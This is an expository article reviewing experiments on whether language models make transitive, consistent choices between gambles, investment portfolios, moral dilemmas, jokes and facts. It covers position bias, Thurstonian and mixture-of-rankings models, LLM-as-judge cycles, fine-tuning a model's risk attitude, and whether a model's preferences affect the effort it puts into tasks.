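An experimenter could test both possibilities by training copies of one language model on the same cyclic comparisons, some with a Bradley–Terry score and others with a preference model. Each copy would then choose between pairs of answers, several times in each order, and between lotteries that never appeared in training. If a copy chose in cycles only among the answers, it might have memorised people's judgments. If only the copies trained with a preference model also chose in cycles among the lotteries, that would be evidence that this kind of training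 had changed how the model makes choices.

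## Language models choosing between gambles

An experimenter can give a language model the same gambles that psychologists give people and repeat each question as often as necessary. The model doesn't remember its earlier answers unless the experimenter supplies them. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024. These models are now several generations old. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

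The experiment used five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's experiment. Each gamble pays either a prize or nothing. This is the first of Tversky's sets:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 7/24 | 1.46 |
| B | 4.75 | 8/24 | 1.58 |
| C | 4.50 | 9/24 | 1.69 |
| D | 4.25 | 10/24 | 1.77 |
| E | 4.00 | 11/24 | 1.83 |

Five gambles make ten pairs. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and in six formats, which gave the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or as bare numbers. They repeated every question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. (Their published list contains one seed twice, so some of the choices may be exact repeats.)

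Each prompt ended with "I choose Gamble", and the model could add only one token. Without this limit, one base model chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither, and then wrote that it couldn't choose.

### Bayes factors for transitivity

For each model, set and format, there were 20 choices per pair. Song and colleagues checked these against two hypotheses, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings. They compared each with an unrestricted hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones. The *Bayes factor* measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

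Bayes factor = P(choices | transitive hypothesis) / P(choices | unrestricted hypothesis)

On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, a Bayes factor above 3.16 (the square root of 10) counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, and one below 0.316 (its reciprocal) counted as substantial evidence against it. Anything in between was inconclusive.

For hypotheses like these, the Bayes factor is the hypothesis's probability after seeing the model's choices, divided by its probability before. Suppose that every combination of the ten choice probabilities is equally likely at the start. Then 12% of the combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and 5% fit a mixture of orderings. If the model's choices raise the probability of weak stochastic transitivity from 12% to 60%, the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.12, or 5. If they lower it to 3%, the factor is 0.25.

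Testing two hypotheses on ten models, with five sets of gambles and six prompt formats, gives 600 Bayes factors. Only 11 were below 0.316, ten of them against a mixture of orderings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt combined percentages with dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format. With 600 tests, a few failures could be due to chance.

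### What the most-probable-winner rule predicts

When two of these gambles are independent, the one with the larger prize gives the better outcome whenever it pays. The other does so only if it pays and the first does not. For A and B,

P(A > B) = 7/24 = 168/576

P(B > A) = 8/24 × 17/24 = 136/576

The rule therefore picks A. The table gives the number of cases out of 576 in which each gamble wins. In the remaining cases neither pays.

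| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 168 | 136 | A |
| B against C | 192 | 144 | B |
| C against D | 216 | 150 | C |
| D against E | 240 | 154 | D |
| A against E | 168 | 187 | E |

The rule prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A. It also prefers D to A, by 170 cases to 168. Three of the other sets have the same probabilities and the same order of prizes, so the rule makes the same choices in them. The published probabilities for the fifth set look like a misprint, because they give one gamble both a larger prize and a better chance than two of the others.

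An agent that followed the rule without error would fail both tests in every format for these four sets, for a total of 48 failures. The ten Llama models had 11 failures in total. Even an agent that erred fairly often would have cyclic choice probabilities. For example, the rule prefers A to B, B to E and E to A. If the agent follows the rule with probability 1 − e each time, the three choice probabilities add up to 3(1 − e), which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 2 whenever the error rate e is below one third. The results are therefore evidence that these models did not reliably follow the rule.

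These results don't completely rule out that the models choose by the probability of success. If the gambles are independent, E beats A by only 19 cases in 576, so an agent that estimated the chances roughly might often get this comparison wrong. The prompts also don't say that the gambles are independent. If one spin of a wheel decided both A and E, and E paid whenever A did, A would give the better outcome in 7 cases out of 24 and E in only 4. The rule would then rank the five gambles consistently, with A first and E last.

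A failed test would not have identified the rule either. The strategy that Tversky expected people to use produces much the same cycle.

The direction of the choices would be more informative. In Tversky's first set, the average payout rises from A to E, so an agent that maximises average payout chooses differently from the rule on eight of the ten pairs. In another set, with prizes from 31.99 down to 16.19, the average payout falls from A to E. An agent that follows the rule would make the same choices in both sets, while one that maximises average payout would reverse all ten. Song and colleagues analysed only whether the choices were transitive, but their code is public, so others could make this comparison.

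### Passing the test by ignoring the gambles

A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would do well on these tests, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders and the model would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time. Its Bayes factor for a mixture of orderings would be close to 20, the highest possible value, because choice probabilities of one half are well within that hypothesis's limits. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be 1, because the data would not show which gamble in each pair the model prefers.

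A mixture of orderings consistently fitted the base models' choices best, as expected if these models mostly ignored the gambles. Song and colleagues suggest that the chat and instruct versions failed more often because further training made their answers more variable. But more variable answers bring choice probabilities closer to one half, which makes the tests easier to pass. It seems more likely that further training gave these models stronger preferences, and that only models with strong preferences can fail the tests.

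A later paper from the same group gives another reason to be cautious about pooling. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averaging newer models' answers over presentation orders and sets of questions could produce a consistent ranking that didn't match the results from any single set.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested newer models and corrected for position bias. They asked twelve models to choose between annual investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. All had to answer with a single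 token, without reasoning first.

Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer directly for the seven models with public weights. For most questions to the other five, they estimated it from repeated answers. They then scored each model on six measures, where 1 is the best score.

| Measure | What earns a score of 1 | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model puts all its probability on the labels of the options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
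| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference on the way to preferring it | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
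| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The transitivity score counts only cases where the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A model that answered at random would score 0.5. Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957, so at most about one chain in 23 turned into a cycle. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857, or one cycle in seven chains. Its score is based on 25 answers per question, so sampling error may have caused some of these cycles by reversing near-ties. Rewording the prompt lowered one open-weight model's score to 0.890.

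### Position and the worse third option

The reflexivity score is 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two labels. A model that picks one of two identical portfolios 90% of the time scores 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000, so they picked the same label practically every time.

This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects close choices. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models kept choosing the same position after the portfolios swapped places. The models never did this when one portfolio was better in both return and risk, but they did it in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk and in 42% of pairs matched to be about equally attractive. Preferences between lotteries that beat one another by small margins could therefore be especially hard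 to test.

The last measure in the table depends on how much the odds of choosing one portfolio over another change when a worse third one is added. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k). Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

A model can also score well here by having weak preferences. A model that always answered at random would get a perfect 1 for both reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on these two measures, and its answers depended least on the differences between the portfolios, while Gemma 4's depended most. A low score for independence doesn't show that adding the third option reversed a model's preference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

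### Risk aversion as evidence against the rule

To measure each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted this utility function:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model is risk averse. The estimates were positive for all twelve models, ranging from 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. A model with a β of 0.003 chooses the riskier portfolio, because the utilities are 5.6 and 7.0, while a model with a β of 0.011 chooses the safer one, because they are 4.5 and −1.0.

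If the returns of these portfolios are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), the most-probable-winner rule always chooses the one with the higher expected return, however risky it is. This is because the difference between the returns is also normal, and its centre is the difference between the expected returns. In the example, the riskier portfolio wins with probability 55%. An agent following the rule would have a β of zero, so the models' risk aversion is evidence that they don't follow it. Their high transitivity scores are consistent with the rule, which ranks normal returns by expected return alone and so cannot produce cycles.

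However, the prompts don't describe the shape of the distributions. A common alternative is the log-normal distribution, under which an investor can't lose more than they invested. The portfolio with the higher median return is then more likely to win, and more risk lowers the median. The riskier portfolio in the example has a median return of 6.1%, against 5.5% for the safer one. If its standard deviation rose from 30% to 35%, its median would fall to 4.8%, and an agent following the rule would switch to the safer portfolio.

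Such an agent would appear to have a β of about 0.004, which is close to the estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An agent that maximises expected log wealth, like the Kelly bettor, would make the same choices. GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 have estimates of 0.007 or more and seem too cautious to be following the rule on either assumption. For the other models, the portfolio choices are weaker evidence.

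### Sure sums, long shots and reasoning

Choices between a sure sum and an unlikely larger one, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, test the rule more directly. An agent that follows the rule takes the $5, while an agent that maximises average money takes the gamble.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered choices of this kind to language models that can reason at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, the models tended to pick the option with the higher average payout. One small model, Qwen3 4B, switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook it. An agent following the rule would switch only when the chance of winning reached one half, however large the prize. This is clearer evidence against the rule than the Llama or portfolio results.

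Tak and colleagues also tested the four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity. Models followed the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Qwen3 4B was also nearly risk-neutral when it reasoned, so the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found in quick answers may not carry over to models that reason.

In their own check, Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. All four remained risk averse, and position bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without the explanation and about 14 with it. Asking an ordinary model to explain itself may not have the same effect as training it to reason.

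Risk aversion is not universal among language models either. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that are now old on a betting game. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, each red or blue, and the player bets some of its points on the colour of the box that holds the coin. Six to nine of the boxes share a colour, so a player who bets on that colour wins at least 60% of the time.

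If a win adds the stake and a loss subtracts it, a larger stake gives a better outcome whenever the bet wins. An agent following the most-probable-winner rule therefore stakes as much as possible, and so does one that maximises average points. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close, staking around 90% whatever the mix of boxes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked over 60%, GPT-4o generally under 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically under 30%. People staked about a quarter when the boxes were split six to four and much more as the odds improved.

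### Installing a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can give a model a chosen attitude to risk by *fine-tuning* it, that is, by training the finished model further. They chose a value of β, calculated the utilities V_A and V_B for many pairs of portfolios, and set a target for the model's odds on each pair:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = κ × (V_A − V_B)

The number κ controls how decisive the choices are. Training then reduced the gap between the model's odds and the target. Additional penalties discouraged the model from favouring a position, answering outside the menu, or changing its odds when a worse third option appeared.

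Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had an estimated β of 0.009 before training. The target values were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs that were not in the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both are outside according to the standard errors they report (0.000003 and 0.000017). The differences between the targets and the estimates are too small to matter in practice.

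Position bias nearly disappeared, with reflexivity scores of about 0.99 for both copies. The almost neutral copy had no cycles. The other had five cycles in 120 chains, for a transitivity score of 0.958, down from 0.994 before fine-tuning. Its training targets all came from a single utility function, which cannot produce cycles, so training on such targets does not guarantee perfectly consistent choices.

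The test portfolios had the same format as those in training, so the new attitude may not extend to other kinds of gamble. A prompt can also change a model's attitude to risk, though less precisely. Tak and colleagues found that prompts describing mild fear made models refuse every gamble.

### Lotteries built to cycle

No published study appears to have tested current language models on lotteries like those Butler and Pogrebna gave to people, which were designed so that the most-probable-winner rule produces a cycle. The evidence of cycles in newer models comes mostly from other kinds of choice, such as the moral dilemmas in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

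Such a test should state that the draws are independent and list every payout with its probability. The lotteries should be new, because Tversky's gambles may be in the models' training data. To tell whether a model chooses by probability of success or by average payout, the experimenter could raise the top payouts until the two criteria disagree on most pairs. The experimenter should also analyze each presentation order separately before pooling the results, and test the models both with and without reasoning.

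Fine-tuning could show whether the test can detect intransitive preferences. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to favour the likelier winner in every pair, with target log-odds of 2, which means choosing it 88% of the time. The choice probabilities around a cycle of three lotteries would then add up to 2.64, well above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. If the test missed this cycle, a pass by an ordinary model would be only weak evidence that its preferences are transitive.

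## Language models comparing moral choices, jokes and facts

Researchers have asked language models to choose between many kinds of options besides gambles, all described in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that the choices of larger models fit a single utility scale better than those of smaller models and form fewer cycles. If that trend continued, traders would have fewer cycles to exploit as models improved. Later experiments with moral dilemmas, jokes and factual questions have found more inconsistency.

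### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". Their 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all now old. They asked most questions ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

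The outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a selection and fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, with average μ and variance σ². The choice probability of x over y is

c(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a difference as large as the square root gives 84%.

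The fitted utilities predicted new choices better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle. The rate fell as exam scores rose, to below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip.

Cycles are not hard to find even at such a low rate. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one. The rate also depends on which outcomes are compared. Cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value, since most models will choose consistently between outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid.

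Some of the options were lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In larger models, the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. But lotteries with even odds are a poor test of whether a model follows the most-probable-winner rule. An agent that followed the rule would be indifferent between the 50% lottery and any sure sum between nothing and $100, so a fitted scale would put the lottery somewhere in the middle of that range, roughly where expected utility puts it too. An 80% chance of $100 would be a better test, because an agent that followed the rule would prefer it to every sure sum below $100.

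### Strong stochastic transitivity as a test

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young challenge the idea that inconsistent answers are just noise around one ranking. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items:

- choose the funnier of two jokes
- choose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, with characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on human moral judgment
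- choose the US city with the larger population
- choose the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, with four wordings, both orders and random letters as labels.

Their test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average share of wins and, for every three items i, j and k in that order, calculate the *deficit*, which is how far c(i, k) falls below the larger of the other two choice probabilities:

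max(0, max(c(i, j), c(j, k)) − c(i, k))

If a model chooses i over j 60% of the time, j over k 80% of the time and i over k 70% of the time, the deficit is 0.1. The test statistic is the mean deficit over all sets of three.

Even a model with one consistent ranking would show some deficit in a limited sample of noisy answers. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another rises with the gap between the two items' average win rates. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations.

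For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### A deficit without a cycle

The gpt-oss-20b example is a cycle, but a model can have a large mean deficit without any cycles. Suppose the average utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The utility of A varies a great deal, with a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have standard deviations of only 0.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives these choice probabilities:

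| Comparison | Choice probability |
|---|---|
| A over B | 63% |
| B over C | 92% |
| A over C | 74% |

A beats C 74% of the time, which is 18 percentage points below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires (92%). But the majority choices are all consistent with the ranking A, B, C.

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is the same for every item, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it, and their simulated answers assume equal noise. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and a model like that need not satisfy it. The deficits are therefore evidence against equal noise but not against a single utility scale.

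A reliable cycle would be evidence against both. In any Thurstonian model, the item with the higher average utility wins more than half the time, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. Counting the cycles of three items in which every majority is too large to be due to chance would test the claim in *Utility Engineering* more directly than the mean deficit does.

### When the same item always comes first

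Chawla and colleagues also repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and option order, to check whether either could explain the deficits. The deficits were still larger than in the simulations. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

Holding the order fixed does not remove position bias, though. Each of these conditions listed the lower-numbered item first in every pair or second in every pair. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and being listed first adds 1.3. If the lower-numbered item is always listed first, item 1 beats item 2 by 2.3 to 2, item 2 beats item 3 by 3.3 to 3, and item 3 beats item 1 by 3 to 2.3. These choices form a cycle even though the model has one consistent scale and a constant bias.

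Averaging over both orders cancels such a bias. Chawla and colleagues did this in their main analysis, and the excess deficits remained in nearly all cases. But they also pooled the four wordings, which could create deficits if a model's ranking changed with the wording. Averaging the two orders within each wording would address both problems.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers come from a mixture of orderings, like the choices of the supervisor who picks a different meeting place each day. They compare the model to a "parliament of thoughts" because it learned from the writing of millions of people with conflicting values. They claim only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings, and they don't claim anything about its inner workings.

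Their statistical model allows up to five rankings. For each answer, it draws ranking k with probability π_k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, to allow for choices that a language model makes at random, and otherwise uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Within ranking k, the probability of choosing i over j is

c_k(i, j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))

where θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k. To describe the result, they calculate an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). Two equally common rankings count as 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

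| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

Asterisks mark estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly. Values near 5 also need caution, because 5 is the maximum and the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four in tests on simulated data.

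On the Moral Machine, people's answers gave an effective number of 2.6 rankings. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, prioritizes children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, prioritizes doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model from the same developer, had a combined ranking almost unrelated to that of Gemma 4 (correlation 0.06).

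The mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, and did much better on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model that gives each item its own variance, or with a model that allows cycles, such as the General Preference Model. Either might have predicted the choices as well as the mixture did.

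A mixture also cannot explain every deficit, because in eight of the 28 cases the method found only one ranking, yet the deficits were still larger than in the simulations. OLMo 3 7B had a single ranking but one of the largest excesses on half-lives, at 0.077. Position bias could account for this, because the reported excess was calculated with the order held fixed, while the rankings come from answers pooled over both orders.

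How long a ranking lasts would matter to a trader. Suppose a model picks at random, with equal probability, from three rankings that together produce a cycle, so that it accepts each swap in a money pump with probability 2/3. If it picks a new ranking for every offer, it will accept all three swaps about 30% of the time. If it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, it will always refuse at least one swap. An experimenter who asks each question in a separate conversation cannot tell these cases apart.

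### Wrong answers about cities and isotopes

City populations and half-lives have a correct ranking, so any cycle in a model's answers must include an error. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small model trained to imitate the full-sized R1, had particular trouble with Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States. Its most common ranking put Denver 41st out of 50, while two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, almost level with New York. Sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

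Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". It isn't evidence that the model likes Denver or has several systems of values about cities. The same method applied to jokes or accident victims could also detect confusion, for example if a model misunderstood a joke under some wordings.

Better knowledge seems to remove factual inconsistencies but not moral ones. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess deficit on cities, but its excess on the Moral Machine was 0.086, among the largest of any model. Its moral inconsistency is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to compare 50 items.

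Consistency is not evidence of knowledge either, since a model that ranked isotopes alphabetically would pass every test of transitivity. Three models had a single ranking of half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of the subject fall back on one uninformative ranking.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether a mixture of orderings could produce a model's choices. They used short descriptions of wrongdoing, each involving a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For each pair of principles, a model had to pick the morally worse violation. They used six groups of descriptions, from most to least severe, and two presentation orders.

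The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. The tests produced 60 sets of 21 choices. The probability of each answer was read directly from the model, so sampling error did not affect the results.

| Criterion | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One ranking agrees with the more probable choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
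| High certainty | The model also follows that ranking with probability at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of orderings | Some mixture of consistent rankings gives all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak criterion in 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty criterion in six. DeepSeek V3.2 met the weak criterion in nine sets but never met the high-certainty one, so its choices usually fit a ranking, but only loosely.

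Having 36 of 60 sets pass is far better than chance. If coin flips decided the favourite in each pair, the 21 results would form a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time. The criterion is also strict, because a single near-tie on the wrong side of 50% can make a set fail. Most of these choices were therefore far from random, even in some of the sets that failed.

A model can have a clear ranking and still not fit a mixture, like the supervisor in the earlier example, whose choice probabilities added up to 2.1, above the limit of 2. Wasson and colleagues conclude that a single ranking usually describes the consistent choices better than a mixture does. This counts against the explanation Chawla and colleagues favour.

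Position bias also complicates this conclusion, because each set presents every pair in only one order. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of descriptions, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other. A strong bias towards one position could make a set fail all three criteria even if the model had a stable ranking.

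When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models satisfied both the weak criterion and the mixture criterion. All four ranked violations of physical care as the most serious and violations of loyalty as the least. Wasson and colleagues regard this agreement as an artifact of averaging. That is a fair objection to combining levels of severity, since the descriptions differ, but averaging over the two orders also cancels position bias, which should make the result more reliable. Averaging over the two orders within each level of severity would show how much of the improvement comes from each step.

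Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias more favourably, as a way of expressing indifference when a question allows only two answers. They found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", when they had no clear preference. They also show that utility models predict choices better after averaging over both orders of the options, which they take as support for this interpretation.

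Even so, a trader could exploit the bias. The model in the earlier example has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and adds a bonus of 1.3 to whichever item comes first. If it holds item 3, a trader who lists his own offer first can get it to swap for item 2 and then for item 1. It will then pay to get item 3 back. Averaging over both orders would give this model a perfect score for transitivity, but the score would miss this weakness because the trader chooses the order.

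### Judges whose rankings depend on the baseline

Developers often use a language model to judge other models, then rank those models by how often each one beats a fixed baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of baseline matters. They used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long out of date, to judge 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions.

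They first looked for cycles in the verdicts on single instructions. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were intransitive for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts changed with the order of the answers.

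Xu and colleagues found that position bias made cycles more likely but was not the only cause. GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where its verdicts did not change with the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties also increased the number of cycles.

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all the instructions and both orders, contained no cycles among the 20 models, yet only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. This can happen because verdicts without cycles can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. When they do, some pair of models will change places when the baseline changes, or tie against one baseline but not another. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, any two baselines rank the models in the same order, apart from ties.

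The earlier Thurstonian example shows such a reversal. B beats C 92% of the time and A beats C 74% of the time, so B ranks first when C is the baseline. But A beats B 63% of the time, so A ranks above B when B is the baseline. In the real data, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Differences this small could partly reflect sampling noise.

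Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is modest, but the ranking no longer depends on an arbitrary baseline.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model might rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to these choices, which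 predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

Many of these comparisons may have been easy, because outcomes in three of the areas also differed in the number of lives saved. The policies had no such numbers, and average accuracy was lowest for them, at 92.1%. That is still high, so the models had fairly consistent rankings.

Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing in both orders without seeing the prompts.

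Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to make sure that the judges could detect a difference. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the version they expected to be better. Seven models and four tasks make 28 combinations.

| Difference between the prompts | Share won | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
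| A plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcomes was small. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The plea for effort improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve their writing over a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

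One possible explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor's promise or treated it as irrelevant, but the results for harmful outcomes make this less likely. When success would fund something harmful, the models' writing won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing from a prompt that named no outcome. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to work for preferred results.

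Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. They took this as evidence that models use their utilities to make decisions. The two findings are compatible, because naming a painting is a choice between outcomes, whereas writing a better essay is work towards one. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

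Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an alarming ranking, such as one that values some nationalities above others, is not necessarily a safety concern, because the model may not act on it. Their experiment supports this for how much effort a model puts into writing tasks. It doesn't show that the rankings are harmless when a model is used to make choices, such as allocating aid or approving purchases.

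The same distinction matters for money pumps. These models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, so a trader could not use their rankings to get extra effort from them. But if a model controls an account and its answers move the money, a trader needs only its agreement to each swap. A cycle in its answers is then enough, even if the model would make no effort to get what it chose. None of these experiments charged a model for its choices, so they leave open whether a fee would change its answers.
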